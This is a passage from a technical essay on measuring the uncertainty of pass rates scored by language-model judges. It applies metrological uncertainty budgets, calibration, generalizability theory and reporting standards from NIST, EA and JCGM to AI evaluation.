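EA's example of correlated errors is a pair of standards that a laboratory compares with the same reference. If the reference value is too high, both results will be too high. The errors in two systems' pass rates are correlated for the same reason when both rates are corrected with the same set of labels. In the earlier example, the corrected rate was 0.714 with a standard uncertainty of 0.040, and the labels contributed 74% of the variance, so if two systems both have this rate, the errors in their rates have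 a correlation of about 0.74. The average of the two rates has a standard uncertainty of 0.038, compared with 0.029 if the errors were independent.

If the correlation is unknown, EA suggests setting an upper limit on the combined uncertainty of the related contributions by adding them directly instead of taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Contributions of 0.020 and 0.029 then combine to 0.049 instead of 0.035.

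EA's procedure is to apply all significant corrections before listing the uncertainties, so a bias belongs in the budget only to the extent that its size or direction is unknown. The judge in the earlier example gave a raw pass rate of 41% to a system whose true rate was 30%. The evaluator should correct the rate to 30% and include the uncertainty of the correction in the budget. Widening the error bar to 11 points instead would just about include the true rate, but the interval would be centred on the wrong value and would reach up to 52%.

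### A worked budget

Suppose a team's judge passes 700 of 1,000 answers, and the corrected rate is 0.714, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that the labels come from an older version of the system, and that the team has edited the judge's prompt since the calibration. The budget then needs three more components, whose values here are only illustrative.

The team regrades some answers with several equivalent prompts and finds that the corrected rate varies with a standard deviation of 0.015. It adds a component of 0.020 for errors in the reference labels, which is plausible even for a careful panel. If two of the 100 answers labelled good were actually bad, and the judge had correctly failed both, fixing the labels would lower the corrected rate from 0.714 to 0.698.

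The team believes the error from the transfer to the new system lies within ±0.05. Treating every value in that range as equally likely gives a standard uncertainty of 0.05/√3, or about 0.029.

| Component | Standard uncertainty | Sensitivity coefficient | Contribution | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 0.0145 | 1.43 | 0.021 | 14% |
| Specificity | 0.040 | 0.41 | 0.016 | 9% |
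| Sensitivity | 0.030 | −1.02 | 0.031 | 30% |
| Prompt wording | 0.015 | 1 | 0.015 | 7% |
| Reference labels | 0.020 | 1 | 0.020 | 13% |
| Transfer | 0.029 | 1 | 0.029 | 27% |
| Combined | | | 0.056 | |

With a coverage factor of 2, the result is 0.71 ± 0.11. The raw result with its usual error bar would have been 0.70 ± 0.03, so the full budget makes the interval almost four times as wide. Grading more answers would reduce only the first row, which accounts for 14% of the variance.

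The table has no row for the choice of judge, because the calibration already corrects for how strict or lenient this particular judge is. The calibration would also cover the prompt's wording if the team had not changed the prompt. The table has no row for the definition of a pass either, on the assumption that the team defined it as the majority verdict of a named panel. Without such a definition, publishing a pass rate for each reasonable reading would be clearer than hiding the disagreement in a wider interval.

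Adding a row for the judge's run-to-run variation would count it twice, because the first row already includes it. EA warns of the same problem with repeated readings, where other sources of uncertainty may contribute to the scatter. Suppose the judge always passes 650 of the 1,000 answers, always fails 250, and passes each of the other 100 half the time. The variance of a single verdict, *p*(1 − *p*), is 0.21. Of this, 0.185 comes from differences between answers and 0.025 from differences between runs. Averaging many runs would remove the second part, but would reduce the standard uncertainty of the raw rate only from 0.0145 to 0.0136.

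### Fixed questions or a wider population

Sampling uncertainty also depends on what the pass rate is meant to describe. If the team only wants to know what share of these 1,000 answers the judge passes on average, differences between the answers don't add uncertainty. The standard uncertainty is then √(0.025/1,000), or 0.005. It is 0.0145 only if the answers represent a wider population.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), NIST's report AI 800-3, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on all similar questions. The usual standard error suits generalized accuracy but is too large for benchmark accuracy. Two systems may therefore differ significantly on the fixed questions but show no clear difference across all similar questions.

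The report recommends generalized linear mixed models as one way to estimate these quantities. The simplest such model resembles Rasch's but treats question difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. Keller and colleagues fitted mixed models to the results of 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, although this depends on their extra assumptions being right.

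Mixed models can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report* describes two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. One involves answering questions about small tables of data, and the other involves judging whether arguments are logically valid. The language models were more consistent on each table question, but their performance varied more between table questions. Repeated runs would therefore reduce the uncertainty more on the logic task, while reducing it on the table task would mainly require more questions.

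These benchmarks have known answers, so the statistical models in AI 800-3 don't need a term for a judge's mistakes. For results scored by a judge, those models would cover only part of the uncertainty budget.

### Generalizability theory

Psychologists developed generalizability theory to study several sources of variation in human ratings at once. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies it to judges. The evaluator first decides what the scores should distinguish, such as good and bad answers, and which conditions, called facets, could reasonably have been different. For a judge, the facets are the prompt wording, the model and the run.

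In a first study, the evaluator has several models grade every answer several times with several wordings, then estimates how much variance each facet and each combination of facets contributes. A second calculation predicts how reliable the average score would be with other numbers of wordings (*n*_w), models (*n*_m) and runs (*n*_r). If only the ranking of the answers matters, the error variance is

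σ²_aw/*n*_w + σ²_am/*n*_m + σ²_awm/(*n*_w*n*_m) + σ²_run/(*n*_w*n*_m*n*_r).

The first term measures how much the ranking of the answers differs between wordings, the second measures how much it differs between models, and the third covers differences specific to one combination of wording and model. The generalizability coefficient is the variance between answers divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance, so it equals 1 if there is no error.

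Kishore demonstrates this with simulated ratings of 120 emails by language learners. The variance between emails was 1.089, and the four error components were 0.052, 0.154, 0.072 and 0.108. With one wording, one model and one run, the coefficient is 1.089/1.475, or 0.74. Five runs raise it only to 0.78, but four calls spread over two wordings and two models raise it to 0.88. Repeated runs of a single configuration had a Krippendorff's α of 0.93, so an evaluator who checked only these would have greatly overestimated the scores' reliability.

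*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) extends the method to the uncertainty of an average score. Three judges decided whether 141 answers from four AI systems were safe, using five wordings. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average, and wording on its own for less than 0.5%. The effect of wording also differed between judges, which added another 12.4%. Wording mattered much more in other experiments, so an evaluator can't rely on an estimate of its effect from someone else's task.

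Messing also shows that more data can make an ordinary 95% interval less reliable. When a single judge and prompt graded comparisons from Chatbot Arena, these intervals had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons but contained the reference value only 78% of the time with 2,000. Additional comparisons narrow the interval around the result for that one configuration of judge and prompt, which may be far from the average over all configurations.

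This test used the average over three judges and five prompts as its reference value, rather than the human votes. It therefore measures how much uncalibrated judges differ, and the evaluator should not include all of that difference in the uncertainty of a result that calibration has already corrected. Averaging over judges also fails to remove any bias they share, such as the preference for longer emails that Kishore built into the simulated judges.

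### Reliability figures that do not describe the judge

Some evaluators use reliability statistics from classical test theory, which need neither human labels nor a second judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, argues that these statistics can mostly reflect the set of answers. One of them, KR-20, measures how consistently the items of a checklist rank the answers:

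KR-20 = *K*/(*K* − 1) × [1 − Σ *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)/*s*²].

Here *K* is the number of items on the checklist, *p*ⱼ is the share of answers that satisfy item *j*, and *s*² is the variance of the total scores. The formula does not separate the judge's effect on the scores from the effect of the answers themselves.

Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade short science answers against ten-item checklists. He had built the answers from known statements, so he knew the correct verdict for every item. On the 180 answers with readable verdicts, the judge was wrong on 4.7% of checklist items. The reliability coefficient KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have looked just as unreliable.

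In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. If all the answers are about equally good, even a very accurate judge gets a low KR-20 because there is little to rank. Errors that cluster in particular answers can also raise KR-20, because they increase agreement between items.

With a pass mark of five items out of ten, the judge made the correct pass-or-fail decision 92.8% of the time. Two other statistics, the dependability index Φ(λ) and Livingston–Lewis accuracy, can be mistaken for this probability. Φ(λ) compares squared distances from the pass mark, and was 0.60 for the judge and 0.54 for the correct verdicts. Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.81 for the judge and 0.78 for the correct verdicts. It reflects whether an answer would still pass with a different sample of checklist items, so it is below 1 even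 when every verdict is right.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) varies the prompt, which gives some information about the judge itself. But it interprets low reliability as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu objects that this reliability also depends on how much the graded answers differ, so the same judge could look capable on one set of answers and incapable on another.

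Estimating a judge's uncertainty requires varying the prompt as well as repeating it. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, asked three judges for 100 verdicts on each question and found that agreement among the judges ranged from 0.17 to 1.00 across repetitions. A single run can therefore be misleading, but a judge that gives the same verdict every time might still change it when the prompt changes.

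The error rates are Zhu's most useful figures for the budget. The judge accepted 10.4% of missing items and rejected 0.1% of those present, so its total scores were too high. Another 30 answers had no readable verdict. Counting them as errors lowers pass-or-fail accuracy from 92.8% to 79.5%. An evaluator who drops unreadable verdicts should calculate how much the result could change if they were included.

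### Comparing two systems

Some uncertainty components cancel when the same judge compares two systems. Suppose a second system has a raw pass rate of 66% on the same 1,000 questions. With the same calibration, its corrected rate is 0.657, so the first system leads by 0.057. Suppose also that the verdicts on the two systems' answers correlate at 0.5, and that errors from wording and reference labels shift both corrected rates by the same amount.

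| Component | In the first system's pass rate | In the difference | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of questions | 0.021 | 0.021 | Partly cancels because the questions are the same |
| Calibration data | 0.035 | 0.004 | Almost cancels because the labels are the same |
| Prompt wording | 0.015 | 0 | Cancels |
| Reference labels | 0.020 | 0 | Cancels |
| Transfer | 0.029 | 0.041 | Does not cancel if the two errors are independent |
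| Combined | 0.056 | 0.046 | |

The transfer component raises the expanded uncertainty of the difference from 0.04 to 0.09, so either system could be ahead. Without it, the first system would appear to be better. If the two systems are similar, their transfer errors may partly cancel, but the team would have to label answers from both to find out.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, shows why more questions can't solve this problem. A judge that is equally strict with every system has no effect on a comparison, and neither does a question that is equally hard for all of them. But a judge may be especially lenient towards one system. With *n*_i questions, *n*_j judges and *n*_r runs, the error variance of each system's score in a comparison is

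σ²_si/*n*_i + σ²_sj/*n*_j + σ²_sij/(*n*_i*n*_j) + σ²_e/(*n*_i*n*_j*n*_r),

where *s*, *i* and *j* stand for system, item and judge, and σ²_e is the variance between runs. The smallest difference that an evaluator can detect is 1.96 times the square root of twice this sum. The second term is the variance due to judges favouring particular systems. It falls with more judges but not with more questions.

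Anand estimated these components from 350,000 judgments by nine judges. With one judge and unlimited questions, the smallest detectable difference was between 0.40 and 1.09 points on a 0-to-5 scale, depending on the question set. The median of 60 improvements reported in published papers was smaller, at 0.28 points. The comparison is somewhat harsh because the nine judges included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one. Scores from a single judge were more reliable on all four question sets when only the six current models were included.

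Asking judges which of two answers is better almost eliminated the differences between judges. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second.

### Type B components as guesses

Transfer accounts for 27% of the variance in the worked budget, and its size depends on limits of ±0.05 that somebody chose by judgment. Metrologists openly allow such judgments, although one may object that the figure is a guess and that dividing it by √3 only makes it look like a measurement. The examples in JCGM's *Type B evaluation of measurement uncertainty* include limits deduced from personal experience.

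According to EA and NIST's uncertainty guidelines, a well-based Type B evaluation can be as reliable as a statistical (Type A) evaluation, especially when the Type A evaluation uses only a few independent observations. For normally distributed readings, a standard deviation calculated from ten readings is uncertain by about 24%, and one calculated from three is uncertain by about 50%.

Studies of judges often use no more than three or four wordings or models. Zhu simulated a study with three wordings in which the true variance between them was 0.175. The variance estimates had a standard deviation of 0.183, so the estimate from a single study could easily be off by as much as the true variance. For the three models in Kishore's example, the 95% interval for the variance in their overall strictness ran from 0.020 to 4.136. A careful judgment based on many earlier evaluations could be more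 reliable than either estimate.

This justifies Type B evaluation in general, but not every number entered in a budget. An inspector can base the limits for a scale's drift on years of records, but few evaluators have similar records of how a judge's error rates change between systems. In Fiedler's biology test, borrowing another model's calibration produced an error of 0.46, more than nine times the limit in the worked budget. A team that has never checked how well a calibration transfers between systems has little reason to choose limits of ±0.05 over ±0.20.

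Leaving the component out would not avoid the guess, because it amounts to assuming that the transfer error is exactly zero. It is better to show how the result depends on the limits:

| Limits on the transfer error | Combined standard uncertainty | Corrected pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.048 | 0.71 ± 0.10 |
| ±0.05 | 0.056 | 0.71 ± 0.11 |
| ±0.10 | 0.075 | 0.71 ± 0.15 |
| ±0.20 | 0.125 | 0.71 ± 0.25 |

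If a decision would be the same in every row, the guess doesn't affect it. Otherwise, the team needs data. NIST recommends varying everything that affects the result as far as practicable, so that the evaluation relies on observations where possible. Here, people could label 200 randomly chosen answers from the new system, and the team could run the judge on the same answers with its current prompt. The transfer and wording components would then disappear. With PPI++, the sampling and calibration components would together be 0.025, as in the earlier example. If the component for reference labels stays at 0.020, the combined standard uncertainty would be 0.032, and the expanded uncertainty would fall from 0.11 to 0.06.

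## What an uncertainty statement should contain and who could back it

People who rely on a pass rate rarely see its uncertainty budget, so the evaluator has to publish the parts they need with the pass rate. Possolo and colleagues expect anyone who claims traceability to provide documents that cover most of these parts, and those documents suit a language-model judge as well as a weighing scale.

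### A specimen statement

This statement reports the 0.71 ± 0.11 from the worked budget, for an imaginary assistant that answers customers' billing questions.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | Share of the assistant's answers in October 2026 that are correct, meaning that most of a five-member panel of billing staff would pass them under guidelines version 4. Each verdict is nominal; the share is a ratio of counts. |
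| Result | 0.71 ± 0.11 |
| Meaning of the ± | Expanded uncertainty with a coverage factor of 2, for about 95% confidence |
| Raw value | 0.70 (700 of 1,000 randomly chosen answers), before the Rogan–Gladen correction |
| Judge configuration | Dated model snapshot, prompt version 7, temperature 0, parser version 2; prompts and outputs on file |
| Reference | The panel's majority labels; possible label errors contribute a standard uncertainty of 0.020 |
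| Calibration | August 2026, with prompt version 6, on 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers from the assistant's previous version; sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.80 |
| Change since calibration | Prompt revised from version 6 to version 7; regrading some answers with several equivalent prompts gave a standard uncertainty of 0.015 for this, which the result includes |
| Conditions | English-language billing questions only; not valid for other assistants or after any further change to the judge configuration |
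| Estimates made by judgment | Error from using the previous version's labels, within ±0.05 |
| Left out | Whether customers would agree with the panel; unannounced changes to the hosted model |

Many evaluators do not say precisely what they measured, as Keller and colleagues of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation point out. Readers given only "71% correct" would have to guess who decides what is correct. They also need the scale type to know which arithmetic makes sense. If the judge gave ratings from 1 to 5, the statement would need either the share of answers at each level or a mean with the agreed spacing between levels.

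The raw value and the two error rates let readers repeat the correction, or update it if better error rates become available. The coverage factor is necessary because some laboratories report one standard uncertainty and others report two. With a factor of 1, the same result would be 0.71 ± 0.06.

The calibration date matters because a calibration describes an instrument at one time. NIST states that its calibration results apply only to the particular device at the time it was tested. In its checklist, NIST has the user check a calibrated instrument just before and just after a measurement. An evaluator can do the same by having the judge regrade a fixed set of labelled answers before and after it grades the 1,000.

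Listing what the interval leaves out keeps readers from assuming that it covers everything. Readers also need a rule for deciding whether to accept the assistant based on the interval. Suppose the company wants at least 65% of answers to be correct. The measured value of 0.71 is above that limit, but the interval extends down to 0.60, and if the errors are roughly normal, there is a 13% chance that the true rate is below 65%. One rule would accept the assistant because the measured value exceeds the limit, while a stricter one would require the whole interval to lie above it. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation is revising its guidelines on such rules and planned to publish them by the end of 2026, according to JCGM's *Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology 28th Meeting* (2026).

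### What evaluators report now

Published results usually contain much less than this. According to Fiedler, it is common to report a judge's raw outputs without correction or confidence intervals. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that call the judge "ChatGPT" without giving a version, or leave out its settings and parts of its prompt, so nobody could repeat the judge's calibration.

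More careful evaluators still cover only part of the list. Forum AI's report on NewsBench gives the number of test items for each task, the experts' agreement and each judge's F1, which is not enough to correct a pass rate. MÖVE, the benchmark for the German public sector, gives intervals from repeated runs and results from a second judge, but does not correct either judge's scores.

### Fiedler's checklist

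Fiedler proposes that every report of a judged result follow seven points:

1. State which quantity the result estimates, and whether and how the evaluator corrected it.
2. Treat a single pass rate and a comparison between systems as different tasks.
3. Describe the calibration set, including its size and whether several systems share it.
4. Give confidence intervals and name the sources of randomness they cover.
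5. Give the judge's sensitivity, specificity and *J*, with intervals.
6. For comparisons, also give the difference in *J* between the systems, with an interval.
7. Weaken the claim if these figures indicate trouble.

This is the most useful of the existing proposals for someone who wants to check a correction. Its main gap is that it treats uncertainty as random variation in samples and runs. It doesn't require any information about who assigned the labels or how many of them may be wrong, and it has no place for a component estimated by judgment. In the specimen, the sampling and calibration terms combine to 0.040. A report could therefore satisfy all seven points with 0.71 ± 0.08, provided it justified using labels from the assistant's previous version. The checklist also doesn't require the judge's prompt, its model version or an expiry date for the calibration.

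### LLJ Cards

Chehbouni and colleagues cover much of what Fiedler leaves out. Their five cards contain 45 questions about the evaluation's context, its criteria, the judge's development, the final judge and the evaluation of its scores. Evaluators have to give the model's version, settings and date of access, show the final prompt and explain how they calculate the score. They also have to say whether they changed the criteria while tuning the judge, and when they stopped tuning.

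Some questions go beyond metrology, such as whether anybody should evaluate the concept at all and whose values the criteria embed. A laboratory could answer every item in the specimen perfectly without considering either of these.

However, none of the 45 questions requires a numerical uncertainty. Chehbouni and colleagues recommend statistical analysis "if appropriate" and accept correlation with human ratings as evidence of validity. Correlation doesn't show how much to correct a score, because it is perfect even when a judge rates every answer exactly one point higher than humans do.

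Their advice on data also combines adjustment with calibration. They recommend using the same examples to improve the judge and to assess its validity, so the final figure may be too favourable. They want this set to include deliberately difficult cases and a random sample. That is a good way to find faults, but error rates from the combined set would not apply to ordinary answers unless the evaluator reweighted the two parts.

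### Measurement trees

The NIST paper *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) proposes publishing the whole calculation behind a score as a tree. The lowest level holds individual ratings, and each higher level summarises the one below using a stated rule, such as a mean or a maximum.

In a pilot, testers and expert annotators rated three AI applications, and the researchers converted their answers to a risk scale from 0 to 10. A meal-planning application scored 6.30 overall. The tree shows that this score came entirely from scripted tests, because the top level takes the maximum of three scores and the other two were lower, at 3.39 for attempts to provoke failures and 2.80 for ordinary use. Readers can also see that the high score came from small samples, which they could not have learned from a single published number.

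People supplied all the ratings in the pilot, so the pilot provides no evidence about language-model judges. The trees also do not yet represent uncertainty, so Greenberg and colleagues decline to rank the applications. Their caution is justified, partly because taking the maximum of scores with random errors biases the result upward. If three branches all have a true score of 3.0 and independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, their maximum averages 3.4. Averaging the converted ratings at lower levels raises the usual question of whether the steps between ratings are equal.

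| Item | Fiedler's checklist | LLJ Cards | Measurement trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the property | Statistical quantity only | Yes | Yes, by parts |
| Judge configuration | No | Yes | No |
| Uncertainty of the reference labels | No | No | No |
| Judge's error rates | Yes | Metric of the evaluator's choice | No |
| Statistical intervals | Yes | Optional | Not yet |
| Components estimated by judgment | No | No | No |
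| When to recheck the judge | No | Yes, for judges in continuing use | No |

### When to withhold the number

Under Fiedler's last point, evaluators should weaken a doubtful claim but must decide for themselves how much. Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) fixed such decisions in advance in *ValueBlindBench*. Four language models made 1,000 rounds of trading decisions in simulated cryptocurrency portfolios and explained each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on six criteria.

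Before any scoring, Chang and colleagues set thresholds for the judges' agreement, using a version of Cohen's κ that counts large disagreements more heavily. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. They would allow a headline claim at 0.4 or above, report only a finding about the method between 0.2 and 0.4, and publish no ranking below 0.2. They also planned to drop each judge in turn and check whether the ranking changed.

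Overall agreement was 0.72, so a conventional report would have published a ranking of all four models. The rules allowed less:

| Claim | What the checks found | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes first | Every judge put it first, and it stayed first without Claude as a judge | Published with a qualification |
| Order of the other three | It changed when Claude was not a judge; a fourth judge found a gap of only 0.04 points (−0.01 to 0.09) between two of them | Withheld |
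| Scores for awareness of constraints | Agreement of 0.20 | Reported as a problem with the criterion |

The qualification comes from 100 explanations written to test the judges. Fifty were correct but no longer than 60 tokens, and fifty were long, confident and wrong. The short, correct ones averaged 1.54, compared with 1.44 for the wrong ones and 4.35 for the ordinary explanations. Since 84% of Gemini's ordinary explanations had fewer than 60 tokens, its scores may reflect brevity more than poor judgment.

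The agreement limit did not catch this fault because the judges shared it, but the explanations of known quality revealed it. A rule for withholding results should therefore depend at least partly on such items. Chang and colleagues reject human experts as the reference because experts can't know how an investment will turn out either. That is a fair point about investments, but it leaves the method's scores without any reference, so they describe the method as a step before calibration.

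For a pass rate with human labels, an evaluator can set a simpler condition. The evaluator should not publish a corrected pass rate that relies on the judge's verdicts if the interval for *J* includes zero, because the labels then do not show that the judge can tell good answers from bad ones. In Fiedler's biology test, the interval for Mistral Large on Gemma 3's answers included zero, running from −0.056 to 0.247. The evaluator can still publish the pass rate among the labelled answers if they are a random sample.

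If a comparison relies on one shared calibration, the evaluator should also check the judge on both systems before publishing the corrected difference. Fiedler simulated a judge with a *J* of 0.3 for one system and 0.6 for the other. Correcting both systems with the same error rates produced more bias than leaving the raw scores alone.

### What an accredited laboratory may use

A reader who can't check a statement may want to know that somebody else has. For ordinary measurements, that is often an accreditation body, which assesses laboratories against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. The standard's clause *6.5 Metrological Traceability* allows for properties that a laboratory cannot link to SI units. The laboratory must then show traceability to another appropriate reference, such as:

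- certified values of reference materials from a competent producer;
- results of reference procedures, specified methods or consensus standards that are clearly described and accepted as fit for the intended use.

A joint declaration from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) and its partner organisations names hardness scales and WHO's reference standards as examples, and adds that a suitable comparison must support the results. The accreditation body IAS (2025) requires laboratories that use the second option to document this comparison, and IAS itself assesses the evidence.

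This wording does not exclude a judge. A panel with published guidelines could count as a specified method, and a set of labelled answers could count as a reference material if a competent producer certified it. "Clearly described" would exclude secret guidelines, such as Forum AI's full procedure for neutrality. "Accepted" is harder to meet. If a developer writes its own definition of "harmful" and nobody else uses it, the developer has described a method that nobody else has accepted.

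The traceability of single verdicts is more contentious than that of pass rates, since ISO considers traceability inapplicable to qualitative values. Possolo and colleagues argue that such a value can be traceable to a reference that the relevant community recognises, though never to SI units. Their example for an ordinal property is the Mohs hardness of minerals, which a laboratory determines by scratching a specimen against ten reference minerals. A traceable rating from 1 to 5 would similarly need accepted reference texts for each level.

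Accreditation would also establish only that a laboratory is competent to provide a service, not that any particular result is right. An accredited evaluator could still apply an old calibration to a new system, so readers would still have to check the uncertainty statement.

### How laboratories compare results

In an interlaboratory comparison, an organiser sends the same material to several laboratories. Each measures it without knowing the others' results and reports a value with an expanded uncertainty. The organiser then compares each result with a reference value, often using

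*E*ₙ = (laboratory's value − reference value) / √(*U*²_lab + *U*²_ref),

where the two *U*s are expanded uncertainties. A result between −1 and 1 is satisfactory, because the stated uncertainties can account for the difference.

Suppose an organiser sends 1,000 answers to two laboratories and has a panel label enough of them to establish a reference pass rate of 0.66 ± 0.04. One laboratory reports 0.71 ± 0.11, so its *E*ₙ is 0.05/0.117, or 0.4. The other reports its judge's raw rate with only a sampling error, 0.75 ± 0.03, so its *E*ₙ is 0.09/0.05, or 1.8. It fails because its stated uncertainty is too small for its error. A laboratory could pass by claiming a very wide interval, so the organiser also has to set a maximum uncertainty.

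Texts are easier to distribute than blood or steel samples because every laboratory receives an identical copy and nothing spoils in transit. But later models may learn the labels, so each round would need new answers. These should come from several systems, including some the laboratories have not used for calibration, so that the exercise also tests whether their calibrations transfer.

A comparison of judges would not test the human labels at the top of the chain. To test them, each laboratory would recruit its own panel to label the same answers under the same guidelines. Suppose five panels give pass rates of 0.64, 0.66, 0.70, 0.73 and 0.77. Their standard deviation is 0.052, none of which is due to sampling of answers, because every panel labels the same ones. If the specimen's definition referred to any such panel instead of one named panel, 0.052 would replace the 0.020 for reference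 labels, and the result would become 0.71 ± 0.15.

Organisers sometimes use the participants' consensus as the reference value. Possolo and colleagues consider this consensus traceable if the participants' results are traceable and the organiser documents them. By the same reasoning, averaging results from uncalibrated judges doesn't produce a traceable value, however many laboratories take part.

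National metrology institutes compare their standards in this way, and must do so regularly for other countries to recognise their certificates. This recognition doesn't make one institute's results traceable to another's standards.

### What NIST, NPL and JCGM have done

NIST has gone furthest in work on AI evaluation itself. It has published a report on statistical models, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation lists the validation of judges and the reporting of results as open questions. The center asks what evaluators should report and what benchmark developers should publish with their benchmarks, but it has not yet set a standard for either.

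NIST's *Metrology Center* is an online catalogue of AI metrics and methods. An entry gives a definition, the characteristics of trustworthy AI it concerns, its main use, references and sometimes software. The entries include measures of agreement between raters, such as Cohen's κ and Krippendorff's α, and benchmarks such as HarmBench, which tests how models handle harmful requests. Anyone can submit a metric, and the review is public. NIST states that inclusion does not imply endorsement or validation, so listing a benchmark there does not make it a reference standard.

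The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) has worked mainly on classifiers for physical and medical data. NPL's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* describes projects on heart rhythms, breast scans, wearable sensors and pollen. NPL also helped found the AI Standards Hub, which brings together people working on standards, and it intends to assess specific aspects of AI systems on demand. NPL suggests that metrology institutes could supply standard data sets, which is close to what a judge needs.

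JCGM is at an earlier stage. Its November 2025 workshop, which consisted of four presentations by experts from metrology institutes and a round table, was meant to help the working group on uncertainty understand what it could contribute. Participants concluded that shared terminology is needed, that metrological principles can help assure the quality of AI data and results, and that uncertainty matters in classification and examination. These conclusions are directly relevant to language-model judges, but the minutes record no decision to write guidance on AI.

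Neither NPL's paper nor JCGM's minutes mention certified reference texts for correctness, helpfulness or harmfulness. Metrology institutes do certify some nominal properties. For a reference material made from ginkgo, NIST identified the species from its DNA and expressed its confidence on a four-level scale, from "ambiguous" to "most confident". NIST certifies an identity only at the highest level, and few texts would reach that level for the label "harmful".

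### Objections to formal schemes

The most immediate objection is the time required. If five people each spend five minutes on each of 200 answers, one calibration takes 83 hours of work, and a company may change its system every few weeks. Possolo and colleagues allow the rigour of a laboratory's checks to depend on what is at stake, and the same should apply here. A developer choosing between two drafts of a prompt can manage without a formal statement. A developer who tells customers or a regulator that 99% of answers are harmless has less excuse for omitting one, since 83 hours of work is little compared with the consequences of acting on a wrong figure.

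The institutes' own limits are harder to overcome. NPL acknowledges that metrology's thoroughness makes rapid development difficult, and that the institutes lack the money and staff of large technology companies. It also expects most institutes to need partners for questions about the social effects of AI. One such question is what counts as harmful, and experience with mass standards gives metrologists no special authority to answer it.

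A formal scheme could still make it look as if a metrologist had answered the question. "Traceable to a national standard" sounds like a guarantee, even though the standard may contain one panel's opinions, so readers may trust a number more than they should. This already happens with physical measurements. NIST has to tell customers not to use its calibration results to imply that it approves their products, and not to treat a NIST report number as proof of traceability. Naming the panel in the definition reduces this risk by showing readers whose opinions they are relying on, but only if they see the definition along with the number.

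A standard may also be set too early. After the judges disagreed about awareness of constraints, Chang and colleagues rewrote that criterion to require explicit arithmetic on cash and exposure. When GPT-5.5 rescored 120 of the explanations, Qwen3 replaced Claude at the top on this criterion. Only one judge tested the new wording, so it may not be better. But a standard that had adopted the first version would have preserved a ranking that depended on vague wording. Chang and colleagues also warn that publishing a fixed rubric gives developers something to optimise against.

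This objection is stronger against standard definitions than against standard statements. Two organisations can report their panel, error rates, calibration date and coverage factor while disagreeing completely about what "harmful" means, and their statements would make the disagreement visible. Comparisons between laboratories could then show which definitions different panels apply consistently, before anybody certifies a set of texts. Certificates can also change. NIST issued one for a cast-iron reference material in 1999 and replaced it in 2019 after re-evaluating the uncertainties.
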